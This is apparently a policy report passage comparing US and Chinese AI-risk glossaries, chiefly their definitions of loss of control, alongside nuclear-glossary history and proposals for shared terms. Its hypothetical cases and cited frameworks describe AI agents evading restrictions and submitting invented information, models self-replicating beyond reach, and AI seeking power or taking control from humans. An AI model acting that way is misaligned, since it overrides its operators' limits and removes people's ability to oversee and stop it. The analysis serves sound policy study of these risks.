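| A pandemic kills a quarter of the world's people, and the survivors rebuild | existential | global catastrophe |
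| A software fault shuts down half of the world's infrastructure for a day | existential | a very bad day |
| AI systems take power from humans for good without injuring anyone | probably neither | existential |

The last row is the most serious mismatch. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI fear this outcome, in which people survive but no longer decide anything. This outcome fits the glossary only if losing power counts as permanent "harm", which the American team does not define.

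A numerical threshold still has advantages. Two governments can check a percentage, at least in principle, but they might never agree on what humanity's potential is. Defense planners also have little use for a category limited to outcomes no planner would survive. The team could have kept its numbers and avoided the confusion by calling the two levels "national catastrophe" and "global catastrophe." Eight months before the Munich meeting, CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) had urged officials and companies to distinguish clearly between catastrophic and existential AI risks, because confusion between them was making policy harder.

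The usual Chinese term for existential risk is 生存风险 (shēngcún fēngxiǎn), literally "survival risk". A Chinese reader would be unlikely to think it could mean a day without electricity. Chinese experts also disagree about whether the phrase is useful. In an article that Tsinghua CISS published in September 2025, Dong Ting, who works on the glossary, describes "existential risks" as an American term that draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems. She thinks it presents American companies as both the source of the danger and the partners everyone needs to control it. But in April 2025 her CISS colleague Xiao Qian argued for cooperation to "address the existential risks of AI", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that studies the danger of superintelligent AI.

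### Controllability and governability

The American team defines AI controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" an AI system's decision-making and output. Governability is the ability to build AI that does what its makers intended, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves. The term comes from the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

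An off switch falls under governability in the American text. In the 2024 Chinese glossary it fell under controllability, which meant that people could direct, supervise, suspend and terminate a system. The American definition of controllability is harder to satisfy because it includes the word "understand". Engineers can shut down a large language model, but nobody can fully explain how it arrives at an answer, so it is controllable by the 2024 Chinese definition but, strictly, not by the American one.

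"Controllable" (可控, kěkòng) is a standard word in Chinese policy. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" military uses of AI. An American who checks his own glossary could read "controllable" as a promise that Chinese commanders will understand how their AI systems reach decisions. The Chinese drafters more likely meant that commanders would be able to stop the systems.

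### Escalation and military crisis

The American text defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold, or provokes a response that crosses one. The threshold only has to be significant to one of the participants, which is sensible because a country can cross a line it does not know exists. The team adapted the wording from a RAND primer for military planners.

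Whether escalation is intentional depends on the intent of the state that caused it. The American definition of unintentional escalation covers two different mistakes. In the first, which strategists often call accidental escalation, a navigation fault might send an American drone over a Chinese base without anyone ordering it there. In the second, often called inadvertent escalation, an American commander might order a drone to jam a radar without realizing that Beijing relies on it to warn of nuclear attack. An apology and a technical explanation might settle the first. The second could happen even if the software works perfectly, and it calls for a discussion of which radars matter.

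The American team also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can begin in two ways:

- A design flaw or technical failure in a military AI system starts a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all.
- A government uses military AI, whether on purpose, by accident or without authorization, in conditions where governments can't tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose.

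In the second situation, nobody controls the crisis, even though every machine may be obeying its orders. Suppose American and Chinese drones are following instructions to jam each other over the South China Sea, and neither government is sure whether a person decided on the latest jamming or the software did it automatically. The American definition already counts this as an out-of-control crisis, though no AI system has escaped human control.

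Chinese officials use 失控 for military AI in yet another way. In March 2026, a reporter asked China's Defense Ministry about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow unrestricted military use of their technology. Spokesman Jiang Bin objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions in war and giving algorithms power over life and death. The statement's Chinese headline called for preventing 失控, and the English headline used "technological runaway". Jiang was mostly objecting to what people choose to delegate, but an American who read only "runaway" would probably imagine a machine that people could no longer control.

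### Strategic stability and dual-use technology

The experts left crisis stability and arms race stability undefined in the 2008 nuclear glossary. The American AI team, however, defined strategic stability as "an impermanent condition under which neither actor has a rational incentive" to start using military force against the other.

This definition of strategic stability is broader than the Cold War one because it covers any use of force, not just a nuclear first strike. If either country had good reason to seize a reef, the relationship would not be strategically stable. The definition is also narrower in that it leaves out arms races. The two countries could double their arsenals every few years and remain stable, as long as neither could gain by attacking.

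Many Chinese scholars would not accept that omission. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), who work at research institutes in Shanghai, divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms race stability when they assess the American military's use of AI. They argue that this use weakens crisis stability by making a preemptive nuclear strike and escalation more likely. They expect it to weaken arms race stability by setting off a race in AI weapons, making the technology harder to control and making each side's forces harder to see. Only the first argument is about stability in the American sense, so an American could reply to the second that an arms race is regrettable but a separate subject.

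The word "rational" narrows the definition further. A commander who attacks because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles may be acting rationally on false information, or he may be blundering. In either case, the balance of forces gave him no reason to attack. Much of the worry about AI in military command is about this kind of error, and it is unclear whether the American team counts it as instability.

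The governments now have the same problem. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026 the two countries agreed to pursue strategic stability, and CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they do not define it the same way. (CFR is the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.)

"Dual-use technology" is the least contentious of the nine terms. It means goods and technologies with both civil and military applications, such as lasers, software and high-end electronics. The American team took the definition from an old State Department web page about the European Union's export controls. Nearly every general-purpose AI model is dual-use by this standard, so the term does not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. It matters mainly in trade, where a government can restrict the sale of a product it calls dual-use. The Chinese white paper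 of 2025 uses the word for a more specific danger, that AI could help people turn ordinary industrial chemicals into weapons.

### Two definitions of loss of control

Americans outside the dialogue were also concerned about loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe traveling to China two weeks before the May summit to present what they call the American case on the subject to Chinese counterparts. By then, the two glossary teams had published definitions that differ considerably.

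The one-sentence American definition of loss of control is "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Its examples of causes are misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) and a capability for deception, self-improvement or self-replication, but other causes also count. If an enemy jams the radio link to an autonomous drone and its operators can neither see nor command it, they have lost control in this sense, even though the drone is doing just what its makers wanted.

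The phrase "unable to direct or oversee" can be read in two ways. In ordinary English, someone who is unable to read or write can do neither, so control is lost only when people can neither direct the system nor oversee it. But a reader could also take the phrase to mean that losing either ability is enough. Under that second reading, people have lost control of a system they can track but not stop, while under the first they have not.

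The team also does not specify which humans it means. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, the company that built it can no longer direct it, but the thieves can. Because the thieves are human, this apparently counts as theft, not loss of control.

The Chinese text is longer and takes a quite different approach. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) is a bilingual report by Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Li notes that Chinese writers have no established definition of loss of control for AI, so he begins with control in general. He defines control as being in charge of a thing and keeping it within bounds, which requires the ability to assess it accurately and correct its course. He counts anything short of this as loss of control.

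The American glossary allows for a middle ground between control and loss of control. A chatbot whose reasoning nobody understands lacks controllability as the glossary defines it, but people can still direct and oversee it, so they have not lost control of it. Li's approach allows only control or its absence. However, he closes with a chart that runs by degrees from loss of control to absolute control, which suggests that his own view is less stark.

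For the AI side of the subject, Li relies mostly on the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from the standards committee TC260. He uses this guidance document as a dictionary, quoting it for a scenario of AI escaping human control, a danger involving weapons, and all four countermeasures he lists.

In the framework's scenario, AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humanity for control. The American definition also includes copying, as well as deception, which the framework leaves out. It omits self-awareness, which is reasonable because there is no agreed test for it and a system could escape control without it.

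Li derives a modest definition from this scenario. An AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. The second condition resembles the American definition but is easier to meet, because losing either effective oversight or effective intervention is enough. For example, a shutdown button that takes an hour to work might not count as effective intervention.

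The first half has no American counterpart. Taken literally, it covers a spam filter that blocks a legitimate email. The Chinese wording is somewhat narrower than the English because it uses 不能 (bùnéng), "cannot", where the English has "fails to". A system that cannot pursue the intended objectives sounds more seriously broken than one that failed to once.

Li then adds two particular kinds. One, taken from a 2025 Chinese white paper on AI agents, is behavioral loss of control, in which an agent leaves its intended course because of a mistaken objective, poor resource management or gradual drift, with unpredictable physical consequences. This definition alone would not cover the spam filter.

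The other kind is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Developers train AI on huge amounts of text, some of which explains the basic science of these weapons. Terrorists could use a model to learn how to design or make them, and existing controls on weapons would stop working. People would then have lost control of the knowledge, though they might still have full control of the AI.

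The English version of this passage has an error. It warns of what terrorists may do "without insufficient management", which literally means that the danger arises when AI is managed well enough. The Chinese reads "if people cannot manage it effectively".

The weapons passage reads more naturally in Chinese than in English. People use 失控 for epidemics, prices and crowds as well as machines, so it is normal to say that dangerous knowledge is 失控. In English, "loss of control" has become the name of one problem in AI safety. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classes it as a type of malfunction and covers biological and chemical weapons in a separate chapter on malicious use. China is among the countries that nominated members of the report's advisory panel, although the panel gave only technical feedback.

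### Two tests from international law

Li ends by borrowing two tests that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for what armed groups do. The stricter one, effective control, comes from a 1986 case in which Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington had funded, trained and equipped. The International Court of Justice found that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes. In Li's summary, a state is responsible under this test only if it directly ordered the acts.

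The looser test, overall control, comes from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which applied it in 1999 to Belgrade's role in the Bosnian war. A state has overall control of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organize, coordinate or plan its military actions, whether or not the state ordered a particular massacre.

Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system" and applying both tests by analogy. The wording fits, since armies also pay for, train and equip AI systems. Under these tests, the army that planned the mission of a drone that hunts tanks without waiting for approval has overall control of the drone. But no officer ordered the strike on any particular tank, so nobody has effective control of that strike. By analogy, the drone would be out of control every time it fired, even if it worked perfectly.

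A bigger problem with the analogy is that the two tests determine who is to blame, while loss of control is about whether anyone can intervene. A government that gave no direct order might have been able to stop the drone and chosen not to. If lawyers applied the effective control test to AI, a state could disown whatever its autonomous weapons did without specific orders, which is the opposite of what China says it wants. The overall control test would be much safer to borrow. Li offers the tests only "for reference", and he may have included them because he is a military lawyer and they are the best-known legal definitions of control.

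### Three cases

**An agent that evades a restriction but can be stopped.** Suppose a company tests an AI agent on office work and forbids it to submit anything to real websites. The agent gets around the rule and submits a form with invented details on a city government's website. The company discovers this six weeks later and cuts off the agent's internet access.

Under the American definition this is not loss of control, because the company could direct the agent and did so by cutting off its access. The weak point is oversight, since nobody noticed the form for six weeks, and people who don't notice what a system is doing are arguably not overseeing it. But it would be a stretch to say they were *unable* to oversee it, since they found the form once they looked.

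Under the Chinese definition this case is loss of control, because the agent did something nobody intended. Sending a city invented details was surely not part of anyone's objective. Even if the agent was still pursuing its assigned objective and only chose a forbidden way to do it, Li's overview also mentions systems that do not follow "established rules".

If a model copies itself to computers its developers can't find and keeps working there, both the English and Chinese definitions of loss of control apply. The definitions can give different results only if the developers can still follow the copies, for instance by watching their traffic, but cannot shut them down. The Chinese definition would still apply because intervention has failed, but whether the English one does depends on how one reads "direct or oversee".

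A developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, but each user can direct their own copy, so the American definition doesn't cover such models. Li's definition might, if the humans who must be able to intervene are the developers. China would have reason to resist that reading, because Chinese companies publish the best downloadable models.

A terrorist asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and the model, which has no safeguards against such questions, explains. This is not loss of control under the American definition, because the terrorist directs the model and can read everything it writes. It is under the Chinese text, because Li lists this kind of weapons knowledge. But the case fits Li's general definition poorly, since the model is running as its makers built it, and if they host it themselves they can cut the terrorist off. If the terrorist wanted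 help with propaganda or a truck bomb instead, the case would not be on Li's list.

Chinese experts sometimes use 滥用 (lànyòng), "misuse", as Americans do. In March 2026, Tsinghua CISS used the term in the title of a collection of essays on terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups that exploit AI. The Munich meeting with Brookings had covered the same subject the month before.

| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
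|---|---|---|
| An agent evades a restriction, but its developer can stop it | No (arguable if nobody notices for weeks) | Yes (arguable if the agent's objective was the intended one) |
| A model copies itself, and nobody can find the copies | Yes | Yes |
| A model copies itself, and people can watch the copies but not stop them | Arguable | Yes |
| A terrorist learns to make a chemical weapon from a model that works as designed | No | Yes (arguable, because only the listed example clearly fits) |
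| A terrorist uses the same model for propaganda | No | Probably not (arguable) |

If the two governments promised to tell each other about every loss of control, perhaps through their new AI incident channel, the United States would report very few cases under its definition. China would report a great many under its own, unless it applied the definition far more narrowly than the wording suggests. Each might then suspect the other of bad faith. Chinese officials could read in the news that an American AI agent had sent a city false information and wonder why Washington had not reported it, while American officials could wonder why Beijing was using an emergency channel to report a faulty chatbot.

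## What the glossaries achieved

Experts who write a glossary together may hope that it will make their own meetings easier, be used by translators, scholars and officials, lead to other documents, and eventually change how governments act. Only the other documents are easy to check, because anyone can read them. Nearly all the evidence for the other effects comes from people who took part.

### Meetings after 2008

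Jeanloz praised the making of the nuclear glossary to Physics Today only a few weeks after the book came out. He was there when it was made, so his account is decent evidence about the arguments over translation, but he couldn't yet know whether later meetings would go better.

The National Academies now list the project as completed, with the impact reviews done and a few terms added, but their project page does not include the findings or the new terms.

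A few terms were added, but this seems to fall short of the routine online updates that Lu and Tian had promised. The expanded book they thought might follow apparently never appeared, since the Academies' press was still offering the 2008 edition in 2024.

In Washington in May 2016, Li Bin gave a less positive account of the dialogues. He thought they were inefficient partly because Americans and Chinese think about nuclear weapons differently. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports that one of his examples was deterrence and compellence, a pair of terms the two teams had defined eight years earlier.

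Li understood the distinction between deterrence and compellence but doubted that anyone could apply it in practice, because large wars grow out of small ones. If one country begins a conventional attack and the other threatens a nuclear strike to stop it, the threat is compellence under the note in the 2008 glossary, since the attack is already under way. But the country making the threat would surely say that it was deterring a larger war. Two experts can agree on both definitions and still disagree about the case, so a glossary could at best have moved the argument from what the words mean to how they apply to a particular war.

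Li's other example was about threats. He said Americans call a country a threat when it has both the ability and the intention to harm them, while Chinese experts speak of security challenges, which include any dangerous situation, even corruption at home. He illustrated this with an American nuclear warhead designed to destroy buried targets. Americans thought it was no threat to China because they had North Korea in mind. Chinese experts thought it made nuclear war more likely, and so harmed China's security whatever the Americans intended.

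A glossary entry could explain to an American in a few lines that "challenge" is not a polite word for "threat", but it would not make Beijing object any less to the warhead.

### Readers outside the dialogue

Interpreters are the most likely users of the nuclear glossary, but they don't cite it when they look up a term like "gas centrifuge" before a meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Academies both offer the glossary online, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many people use it.

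*Nuclear Safety and P-5 Glossary* (Duta 2016), an article by a researcher at the University of Bucharest, cites the 2008 book once, in a footnote to a passage about terms for the security of nuclear materials. It then discusses the P5 glossary for several pages, mostly its definitions for international inspections. The citation is minor, but it shows that the book reached someone who was neither American nor Chinese.

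Officials are the glossary's most important intended readers, but none seems to have said publicly that it helped in a negotiation. An official may still have used it without saying so, since people rarely mention consulting a dictionary.

### The P5 glossary

The Academies' largest claim for the 2008 project is that it "led to a government-to-government effort", the P5 glossary. The P5 are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five countries the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear weapon states.

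The five countries' regular meetings on nuclear weapons began with a British proposal in February 2008, when Des Browne, the defence secretary, offered to host their nuclear laboratories for technical talks on verifying disarmament. The first conference took place in London in September 2009. Hoell and Persbo (2020), in *Overcoming disunity*, a report for the European Leadership Network, write that the five agreed there to produce a glossary. The five set up a working group in 2011. A joint statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) says the purpose was to make their nuclear consultations more efficient.

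China led the work. It asked for terms, received more than 2,000, and then led a group from the five countries that cut the list to between 200 and 300 (Chandley 2015, *The "P5 Process" History and What to Expect in 2015*). The experts met in Beijing every September from 2012 to 2014. The second meeting set milestones for finishing in time for the treaty's 2015 review conference, according to a joint statement by the five governments published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

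The P5 Working Group met its deadline for the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015), which defines 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. China's mission to the UN submitted it on behalf of all five countries on 4 May 2015 (United Nations, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China*, 2015).

The five governments write in the foreword that the glossary has no legal status and commits no country to any position. The unofficial experts who write AI glossaries include much the same warning. Neither kind of glossary binds a government, but a government can't deny involvement in an official one.

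The evidence that the 2008 project led to this one is weaker than the Academies' sentence suggests. The timing fits, because the five governments agreed on a glossary less than ten months after the Academies launched theirs. China had just gained experience of this kind of work, and the same Beijing publisher printed both books. There is also a small similarity in the Chinese. The 2008 compilers noted that "warhead" has two Chinese equivalents, and the P5 experts print both, 核战斗部(核弹头), in defining arms reduction.

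The foreword to the P5 glossary, however, begins its history in 2011 and does not mention the 2008 glossary. An official from one of the five countries told Hoell and Persbo that the idea came from American and Soviet experience of negotiating treaties. The Academies also have an obvious interest in claiming influence and offer no details. The 2008 glossary was probably one influence among several, most likely through China's decision to lead the work.

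### What the five governments left out

The P5 glossary is mostly about inspections and materials. Its chapter on non-proliferation fills more than half of the main text, while the chapter on arms control and disarmament has only 15 terms. The section on strategic policy has a single entry, "nuclear parity", meaning the perception that two countries' nuclear forces are roughly equal. The English index has no entry for "deterrence", "no first use" or "strategic stability".

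| Term | Nuclear glossary, 2008 | P5 glossary, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | one definition, from the Pentagon | no entry |
| No first use | translation only | no entry |
| Nuclear explosion | a definition and a long note | no entry, though its effects and monitoring have entries |
| Nuclear weapon | four definitions | one definition |
| Security, as distinct from safety | 保安 (bǎo'ān) for weapons, but 安全 (ānquán) in the title | 安保 (ānbǎo) |

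The missing entry for "nuclear explosion" is surprising, because American and Chinese physicists had already agreed on a definition. But the physicists did not speak for their governments, and it is politically awkward to decide how small a release of energy counts as a test. American officials have since accused both Russia and China of secretly conducting very small tests. A common definition would have made clear what the accusation meant, though not whether it was true.

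The single definition of "nuclear weapon" may be less of an advance on the four in the 2008 glossary than it looks, because its wording differs between languages. The English text defines a nuclear weapon as a "weapon assembly" that can produce an explosion from nuclear energy. The French text calls it a weapon system (*système d'arme*), and the Russian text uses комплекс (*kompleks*), a word Russians also use for a missile together with its launcher. The 2008 glossary had recorded that Russian writers tended to include the missile when they used the term "nuclear weapon". The governments may have agreed on one definition partly because it reads a little differently in each language.

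The P5 experts improved on the 2008 book's translation of "security". They titled their sixth chapter 核安全与安保, using 安全 for safety and 安保 for security, so a Chinese official can tell whether an entry is about accidents or theft. This usage was not yet settled in China, where the government called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 核安全峰会, using the word for safety.

### Critics, defenders and a second edition

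Countries without nuclear weapons had hoped for disarmament, and the glossary disappointed some of them. Even before it appeared, Chandley reported the complaint that many of its terms were already in other glossaries. Hoell and Persbo, who interviewed more than 60 officials and experts, found the same objection afterwards. Critics said that the five nuclear-weapon states had borrowed definitions from the IAEA, the test-ban treaty and American–Russian agreements, and had left out disarmament terms. One critic called the work "adding insult to injury", because the five were also questioning whether their earlier disarmament promises still applied.

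The complaint about disarmament is largely fair. The glossary has no entry for irreversibility, although countries without nuclear weapons have long insisted that cuts should be irreversible. It defines "nuclear disarmament" as the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons "and any measure contributing" to that goal. This definition is so broad that the governments that wrote it could count the glossary itself as disarmament. The definition of "transparency" also favors them, because it covers only what a state discloses voluntarily.

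An official from one of the five countries defended the work to Hoell and Persbo as "nuts and bolts" preparation for disarmament. The official thought the complaint about borrowed definitions missed the point, because five governments that adopt an old definition reaffirm it. This is a good argument for terms such as "significant quantity", the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a bomb, because the inspectors' definition works only if everyone accepts it. The argument doesn't apply to deterrence, which has no accepted definition to reaffirm. Li Bin pointed to several such gaps in 2016, but he and Rose Gottemoeller, then the American undersecretary of state for arms control, still thought the glossary was a necessary step.

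In Beijing in January 2019, the five governments agreed to start a second phase. Their experts met there in February, August and December of that year, and in London in February 2020. China wanted a long document that would show how much the five had done since 2015. Officials from other countries doubted that the five could define so many terms in the time left. Hoell and Persbo thought the five had to balance adding existing definitions against resolving "disagreements on challenging terms".

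The P5 Working Group's second *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) adds only 60 terms. China submitted it on behalf of all five states on 31 December 2021, in a United Nations working paper, *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2021). It has a new chapter on verification and some useful corrections. For example, the 2008 glossary translated "reentry vehicle" as 弹头 (dàntóu), which can also mean "warhead". The new one uses 再入飞行器 (zàirù fēixíngqì), literally a craft that reenters the atmosphere.

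The section on strategic policy grew from one term to three:

- To "de-target" is to keep missiles from being aimed at any country's territory in peacetime.
- "Nuclear declaratory policy" is whatever a government announces in public about its nuclear forces.
- "Positive security assurances" are promises to help a country without nuclear weapons if someone attacks or threatens it with them.

The section has no entry for negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that don't have them. China makes this promise unconditionally, while the United States attaches conditions, so writing a shared definition would have drawn the experts into a policy dispute. "Declaratory policy" is easier to define because it covers both China's no-first-use pledge and the US refusal to make one.

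The five nuclear-weapon states may not produce a third edition of their glossary. In 2015 they wrote that they intended to update it eventually, but in 2022 they wrote only that they would keep discussing its topics.

By then the five governments were discussing the hard questions elsewhere. Since 2019 Britain had led separate talks among them on nuclear doctrines, in which each government explained when it might use its weapons and the others questioned it. In 2020 they made these talks a permanent part of their meetings. Officials from all five told Hoell and Persbo that the talks were immensely valuable, but declined to name any misunderstanding the talks had cleared up.

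### Nuclear policy since 2008

There is no evidence that either nuclear glossary changed a government's policy, and relations between the five nuclear powers have worsened since the glossaries appeared. The five held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018. The United States and China held official arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, estimates that China's arsenal about doubled between 2020 and 2025. It also notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years.

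A shared glossary helps officials understand each other, but it can't make them believe each other. Hoell and Persbo quote a Chinese official who called the no-first-use policy "crystal clear", and a Western official who asked why China had not promised to stop making material for bombs if it didn't plan a much larger arsenal. The officials understood each other's vocabulary but disagreed about what China intended.

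The Arms Control Association's *The Art of the Possible*, written after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, similarly argues that the P5 meetings as a whole never had the power to counter that kind of hostility. The 2008 glossary was meant only to make misunderstanding less likely, so larger arsenals are not evidence that it failed. But they do limit what one can claim for it, because most of the mistrust evidently had causes other than language.

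### What the AI experts say

Colin Kahl called the AI glossary one of the key outcomes of the Brookings–CISS dialogue (Xu 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*). His point that shared definitions had been lacking implies that the glossaries helped. He was speaking at a Brookings Institution event in January 2025, when the texts were only four months old, and none of the panelists gave an example of an official, a company or an interpreter using the definitions.

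Dong Ting said that talking about terms had created "conceptual meeting points". In discussing meaningful human control, the teams tried to see how each country's technology and attitudes to security shaped its understanding of the term. She thought some of the differences concealed shared concerns.

Dong also noticed during the terminology work that the American team was more confident than the Chinese team that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking across the board) was coming. She attributed this partly to philosophy, because she thinks Chinese thinkers treat intelligence as something that grows through experience and is never complete. She also said that Chinese start-ups need to make money sooner. The commercial explanation is easier to believe. In the same discussion, Xiao Qian pointed out that Chinese scientists were in a "very fierce debate" about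 it, with some convinced that such AI was near.

Two governments that expect very different things from AI will also prepare for different dangers. The teams learned of this difference in expectations by discussing definitions, which is probably the best evidence that the work helped the participants.

Xiao thought the dialogue had met its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, though bad relations between the two countries had limited its progress. According to Xiao and colleagues, the teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, and each side had issued three reports on terminology. Xiao has said that the P5 glossary was a precedent for their work, so if the Academies are right about that glossary's origins, the nuclear experts of 2008 also contributed indirectly to the AI glossaries.

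The glossaries' effect is hard to separate from that of everything else the teams did. Chris Meserole listed definitions as one of several things that built trust. The teams also kept the early rounds private, exchanged memos, and had dinners together before the pandemic forced them online. They played war games in mixed teams, in scenarios where Jacquelyn Schneider made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Any of these could explain why the participants now understand each other better.

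No study compares dialogues that have a glossary with dialogues that don't. Such a study would be hard to do because the meetings are private and nobody counts the misunderstandings. It might also mislead, because two groups that can agree to write a glossary are already on better terms than most. CISAC and CSGAC had been meeting for almost 20 years before they finished theirs. If a study found that dialogues with glossaries go well, it would not show whether the glossaries helped or the good relations came first.

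The people who praise the glossaries also wrote them, paid for them or ran the institutions that published them. They may still be right, and only they know what the meetings were like. But none of them has much reason to call the work a waste of time, and anyone who thought it was would probably have stopped coming.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The strongest claim for the AI glossaries is that they led to an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The glossaries had come out eleven weeks earlier. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, told the January event that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary."

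No public evidence supports this. Kahl, speaking minutes earlier, was much more careful. He said that human control of nuclear launches was an area of agreement that had emerged in the Track II discussions, and that the participants were proud when the two presidents endorsed the principle. He was talking about the dialogue, not the glossaries, and did not say that the discussions had caused the agreement. Sun Chenghao, who co-wrote the 2024 glossary on the Chinese side, describes the Lima understanding in the CISS collection of June 2026. He places it after the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and doesn't mention the glossaries in connection with it.

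The idea was also older than the definitions the two teams published in August 2024. The United States had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in any decision to use its nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

The dialogue may still have helped. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023, and several of the Chinese participants had served in the military, so both teams could pass ideas on to their governments. The proposal may have been easier to accept if Chinese officials heard from their own experts that the Americans were serious about it. But nobody has published a memo, a briefing or an official's recollection showing that this happened.

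The understanding shows no sign of the glossaries' influence either. The presidents did not define human control, and the two teams' definitions of "meaningful human control" would lead to different results. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and a president approves a launch a few minutes later based only on that report. This meets the Chinese team's requirement that a human confirm the strike, but it may not meet the American team's requirement that the human know enough to make an informed decision. Both teams were writing about battlefield weapons, so neither definition was meant for this case, which is the one people worry about most.

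Sun wants the two countries to go further. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems is unrealistic, and suggests breaking these systems and possible conflicts down into steps to find the risks in each and agree on red lines. He would also extend the principle of human control to other powerful strategic weapons. The two countries would first have to agree on which weapons to include, and he proposes that Track II experts start on this.

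## Proposals for a shared lexicon of AI safety terms

Several experts besides Sun want Americans and Chinese to agree on more AI terms, but nobody seems to have published a full plan, with a list of words and a group to define them. The closest was the manual that the Chinese team in the Brookings–CISS dialogue described in April 2024, which became two separate glossaries. Later proposals have been shorter and vaguer. They became more urgent in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but did not publish a definition of an AI incident.

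### Who has asked for common terms

The clearest request came from another Track II group, which discusses the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York organization that runs exchanges between the two countries, convened it in Beijing in October 2025 with a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. According to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), the two delegations agreed that 安全 (ānquán) does not "map cleanly" onto American notions of AI security. They urged both governments to "redouble efforts to find common ground" on the concepts of safety and security and to start official talks about them. They also wanted AI companies and safety experts to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, protected from shifts in US–China relations.

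A shared lexicon would be hard to write because Americans themselves use the terms differently. The delegations write that Americans use "AI security" mainly for weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. Most American researchers would classify loss of control as AI safety, but the Trump administration prefers "security", and in 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. A lexicon would therefore need two American entries for "AI security" as well as a Chinese one.

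Xiao Qian put terminology on her short list in May 2026 and went further in an August essay for Foreign Policy, which Tsinghua CISS republished in both languages. She thinks the two countries could converge on how they report incidents and classify risks, and suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She would start with the International AI Safety Report's three categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. She also proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities involving AI, and agreed categories of critical infrastructure to protect. Either list would amount to a small joint glossary, because a government can't avoid a forbidden activity unless it knows what the other side thinks the list covers.

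In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun asks for risk tiers and classifications "acceptable to a broader range of countries". He evidently means more than two governments, which would slow the work. Kahl's proposal for "mutual definitions" of dangerous military actions is narrower than the others.

| Who | Terms | Who would write them | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese team in the Brookings–CISS dialogue, April 2024 | 25 to begin with | the dialogue's experts | one manual, later two texts |
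| Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | safety, security | officials, in new talks | common concepts, no text specified |
| Kahl | dangerous military actions, accidental and unauthorized disruption | the two countries | shared definitions |
| Sun, June 2026 | risk tiers and classes | the two countries, with others in mind | shared framework |
| Xiao, August 2026 | incident reporting, risk classes, protected infrastructure | officials and a technical group | shared lists |

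Hardly anyone argues publicly for extending the parallel glossaries. The two teams simply extend them.

Most terms can have separate American and Chinese definitions, since an American who wants to know what a Chinese author means by "trustworthy" can look it up. Terms that are used to decide when to send an alert need a single shared definition. Otherwise the two governments will report different events, as they would under the two teams' definitions of loss of control.

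### Definitions they could borrow

The nuclear experts of 2008 looked for definitions in international documents first. An AI team that did the same would find a fair amount.

The obvious starting point is ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard that defines over 100 AI terms. The committee that wrote it has an American-run secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing. China's own AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, came out a few months later and gives an English equivalent for each Chinese term. Together, the two standards are the closest thing to a bilingual AI vocabulary that specialists from both countries have contributed to.

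Adopting some of the entries would cause immediate problems. In the ISO standard, a system is controllable if a human or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. That is close to the Chinese team's 2024 definition but omits the American requirement that people understand the system. Under the standard, a system is autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention. Neither a tank-hunting drone nor the Phalanx gun meets that definition, so the Pentagon would have to rewrite its directive to match. The standards were also written for engineers and contain little about accidents.

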